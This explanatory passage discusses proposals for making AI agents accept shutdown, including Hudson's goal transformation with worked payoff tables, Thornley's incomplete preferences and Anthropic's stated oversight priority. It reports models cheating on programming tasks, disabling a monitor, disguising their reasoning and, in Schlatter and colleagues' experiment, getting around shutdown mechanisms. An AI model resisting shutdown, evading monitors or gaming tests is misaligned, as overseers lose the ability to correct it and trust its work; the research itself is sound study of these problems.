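Suppose the target is worth 10 points, the detour loses 1 point, and the tile asks for shutdown half the time. If designers only forbid the agent to refuse a request, it will press the button, for 9 points, instead of going straight and averaging 5. If they pay it for shutting down, it may cross the tile repeatedly until it triggers a request. Hudson's transformation has three parts:

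1. It lets the agent refuse any correction at no cost, so the detour becomes pointless.
2. It scores each action by what the agent predicts it would achieve under the original goal if it refused, whether or not it actually refuses.
3. It adds a small bonus for accepting, here 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight and accept | 5 | 10.1 |
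| Press the button and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and stops if asked. It earns its whole reward when it chooses an action, so nothing that happens afterwards affects that reward. Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until someone sends a correction, and that it lets people interrupt an action under way. The proof assumes that the original goal does not include its own survival, and that the world responds to what the agent does rather than to what it wants. People also have to send corrections through channels the designers chose in advance.

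In a test with language models, Hudson set programming tasks that the models could pass only by cheating. He told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they intended to cheat. The figures are averages for three models:

| | Original goal | Original goal, told it could disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
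| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal almost eliminated resistance to the monitor but had no effect on cheating. Hudson described the goal to the models in a prompt, so the test shows that they can follow such a goal when told to. He expects training to instil it more robustly, but hasn't yet tested this with language models.

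The transformation gives the agent no new reason to ask questions or reveal a problem. Hudson says any reason to keep people informed has to come from the original goal. An agent that scores 10 points for every yes will therefore still prefer the leading question after the transformation. He also notes that the method doesn't discourage ways of preventing correction that have no downside for the agent. Slanted wording could be one of these if it takes no more words than neutral wording.

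Thornley, a philosopher, has proposed removing the incentive in a different way, by giving the agent itself incomplete preferences. As Hudson describes it, the agent compares only histories of the same length. It would rather sort 300 files in an hour than 200, but it has no preference between working for an hour and stopping after ten minutes, so it won't give anything up to avoid a shutdown. This method doesn't require uncertainty about what people want. Clark's argument doesn't apply to it either, because Clark assumes that the agent can rank all outcomes. Hudson objects that the method can make an agent less useful, and that it treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain.

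Thornley asks that the agent neither prevent people from pressing the shutdown button nor cause them to press it. The second requirement could discourage honesty, because a robot that mentions the faulty bracket may well cause its operator to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that requirement because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

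### Anthropic's stated policy

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives top priority to not undermining human oversight because a model's values may be flawed. A model can accept this reason even when it feels sure of its values. If training had given it bad values, it might be just as confident in them as in good ones, so its confidence is poor evidence that it needs no correction.

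This priority limits how a model may resist people, but a model could respect it without asking them anything. It is also only a statement of what Anthropic wants, and a model might not follow a written instruction. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown came from the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it came from the user.
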